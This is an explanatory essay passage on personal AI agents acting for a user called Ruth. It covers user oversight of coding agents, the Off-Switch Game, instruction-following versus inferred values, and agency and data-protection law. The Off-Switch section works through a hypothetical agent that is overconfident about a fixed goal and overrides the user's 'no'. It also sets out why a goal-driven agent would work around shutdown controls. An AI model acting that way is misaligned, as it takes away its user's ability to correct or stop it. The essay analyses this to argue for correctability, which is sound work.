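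In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Anonymous notes on the study at jc-aiwiki put the figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Growing trust is one explanation. But Anthropic acknowledges, in the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise may come from people who learned to change a setting they had never liked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

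Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and the notes at jc-aiwiki record a rise in the interruption rate from 5% to about 9%. These users seem to have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent more generally. This can work for a programmer who is at the screen and can test the result. But Ruth can't interrupt an agent that accepts an invitation while she is asleep, and nothing in her diary will look like an error afterwards, because a call at bedtime is a valid appointment.

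### Why an agent should accept correction

All these controls assume that the agent won't work around them. An agent that only pursued a fixed goal would have a reason to do so, because it can't achieve the goal once its user has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley analysed an agent that instead tries to do what its user wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. This uncertainty gives the agent a reason to let the user switch it off.

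The agent is considering an action worth U to the user. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide. In the simplest version, she knows U, so she allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Acting at once is worth E(U) on average, and deferring to her is worth E(max(U, 0)), which is never lower.

Suppose Ruth's agent is considering whether to accept a two-year post on her behalf. It estimates that this would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3:

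acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

deferring to Ruth: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The difference of 6 is the expected loss she prevents by saying no. If the agent were certain the post was worth +10, both choices would be worth 10 and it would gain nothing by asking. Even a small drawback to asking would then make acting alone the better choice.

One objection is that users make mistakes. If Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth 7 − 13ε. That is still better than acting alone unless she is wrong more than about 46% of the time. But the more confident the agent is, the less error it should tolerate by its own calculation:

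| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a user who is never wrong | Defer to a user who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With a user who errs 10% of the time, the agent does better on its own once its confidence passes about 95%. An agent with two years of data about Ruth might easily reach that figure, but it shouldn't stay there for long, because her goals can change. Suppose the agent was 99% sure when she last confirmed the goal, and that a change of goal would make the action harmful. If the goal changes at a rate of 0.1 a month, as in the earlier example of the management course, the agent's confidence should fall below the threshold in about 13 days. If the goal changes once in ten years on average, the fall should take just over five months.

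This argument works only if the agent knows that goals change. An agent that assumed they stay fixed would remain 99% sure that the action was good, and would misread Ruth's objection. When she says no, either the action is good and she is wrong (0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099), or it is bad and she is right (0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009). The first is eleven times as likely, so the agent would still be about 92% sure that the action was good, expect it to be worth 7.5, and go ahead against her wishes.

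Uncertainty gives an agent a good reason to accept correction, but a user can't rely on it, because it fails when the agent's model of her is wrong, which is when she most needs to stop the agent. A stop command should therefore work without the agent's agreement, through software that cuts off its tools and payments. The game is also a simplified model, since today's assistants don't calculate these values before they obey. Their willingness to stop depends largely on how developers have trained them.

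### Current instructions or inferred values

The same disagreement arises in the design of the whole agent. The agent could follow Ruth's current instructions and check with her when they are unclear, or it could work out what she values and act on that, even when she has said something else.

The best argument for following instructions is that an agent doesn't have to be right the first time. If it has roughly understood Ruth, she can ask it to explain what it is doing, correct it, or tell it to stop, and each correction makes the next one easier. Mistakes about her values are harder to repair, because an agent that trusts its own judgment over hers may treat her correction as an error, as in the calculation above. An instruction is also short enough for Ruth to check, whereas the agent's picture of her values would rest on years of data.

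Relying on instructions has problems too. An agent that followed Ruth's instruction to "book the cheapest fare" to the letter would still be putting her on dawn flights. People give instructions when they are tired or angry, and a thief with Ruth's phone could give them too. An obedient agent would also help a user harm someone else, and this danger grows with the agent's abilities. A standing instruction to check what the user means before doing anything important is a partial remedy. It catches misunderstandings, but it doesn't prevent harm when the user means what she says.

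A personal agent can use its inferences about a user's values to interpret her instructions, choose among the options she has allowed, or decide when to ask her. It shouldn't use them to go beyond the authority she has granted or to override a command to stop.

An agent should ask before it drops an existing commitment as well as before it makes a new one, because doing less can also cause harm. If it inferred that she was short of money and stopped paying the nursery, it could do more damage than if it kept paying. The main exceptions to following her latest instruction are limits that protect other people and the few cases in which she has deliberately bound herself in advance.

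### What the law adds

Someone who appoints a human agent can generally withdraw the agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract between them. But a third party who has reason to think the agent still has authority, and hasn't heard otherwise, may be able to hold that person to a deal the agent makes. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense, and a court would probably treat its bookings as Ruth's own. If she withdraws its permission on Tuesday, she is likely still bound by the ticket it bought on Monday. She should also tell anyone used to dealing with it that she has withdrawn its permission. Separately, British law lets her go through her bank to withdraw consent to future payments in a series.

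Data protection law gives her rights over the record itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, she can ask a company for a copy of her personal data, have inaccurate data corrected, and in many cases have data erased. The company normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. If the company relies on her consent to use the data, it must make withdrawing that consent as easy as giving it.

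The regulation also requires companies to keep personal data up to date where necessary, which applies to records of goals a user no longer has. "Ruth accepts evening meetings" becomes inaccurate once she stops, but "Ruth accepted evening meetings before her child was born" stays true, so the right to correction wouldn't normally remove it and she would have to ask for erasure. Erasure has exceptions, such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim. It is also much harder to apply to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

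Ruth's right to move her data is narrower than her right to see it. She can get a machine-readable copy of the data she provided, which regulators take to include records of her activity, but not of what the company has inferred from those records. She could take her messages and booking history to another provider, but the old one wouldn't have to hand over its conclusion that she is ambitious. This may not be a great loss, because a new agent could ask her about her ambitions.

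These rights only help if someone can exercise them. If Ruth lost the mental capacity to make decisions, an ordinary legal agent's authority would usually end. In England and Wales she can prepare for this with a lasting power of attorney, which lets a person she trusts act for her, but she can't appoint software. Her AI agent might carry on as before, and a proposal sent to Ruth for approval would get no answer or an unreliable one. Her attorney would need to know about the AI agent and have a lawful way to pause it.

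Death ends the authority a person has given an agent, and the EU and British data rights cover only the living. Ruth's executor could close accounts and cancel bookings, but might not find every permission, and the provider may not hear of her death for months. Expiry dates help because they don't depend on anyone knowing she has died. If every permission lapsed three months after Ruth last confirmed it, the agent would stop acting for her within three months of her death.
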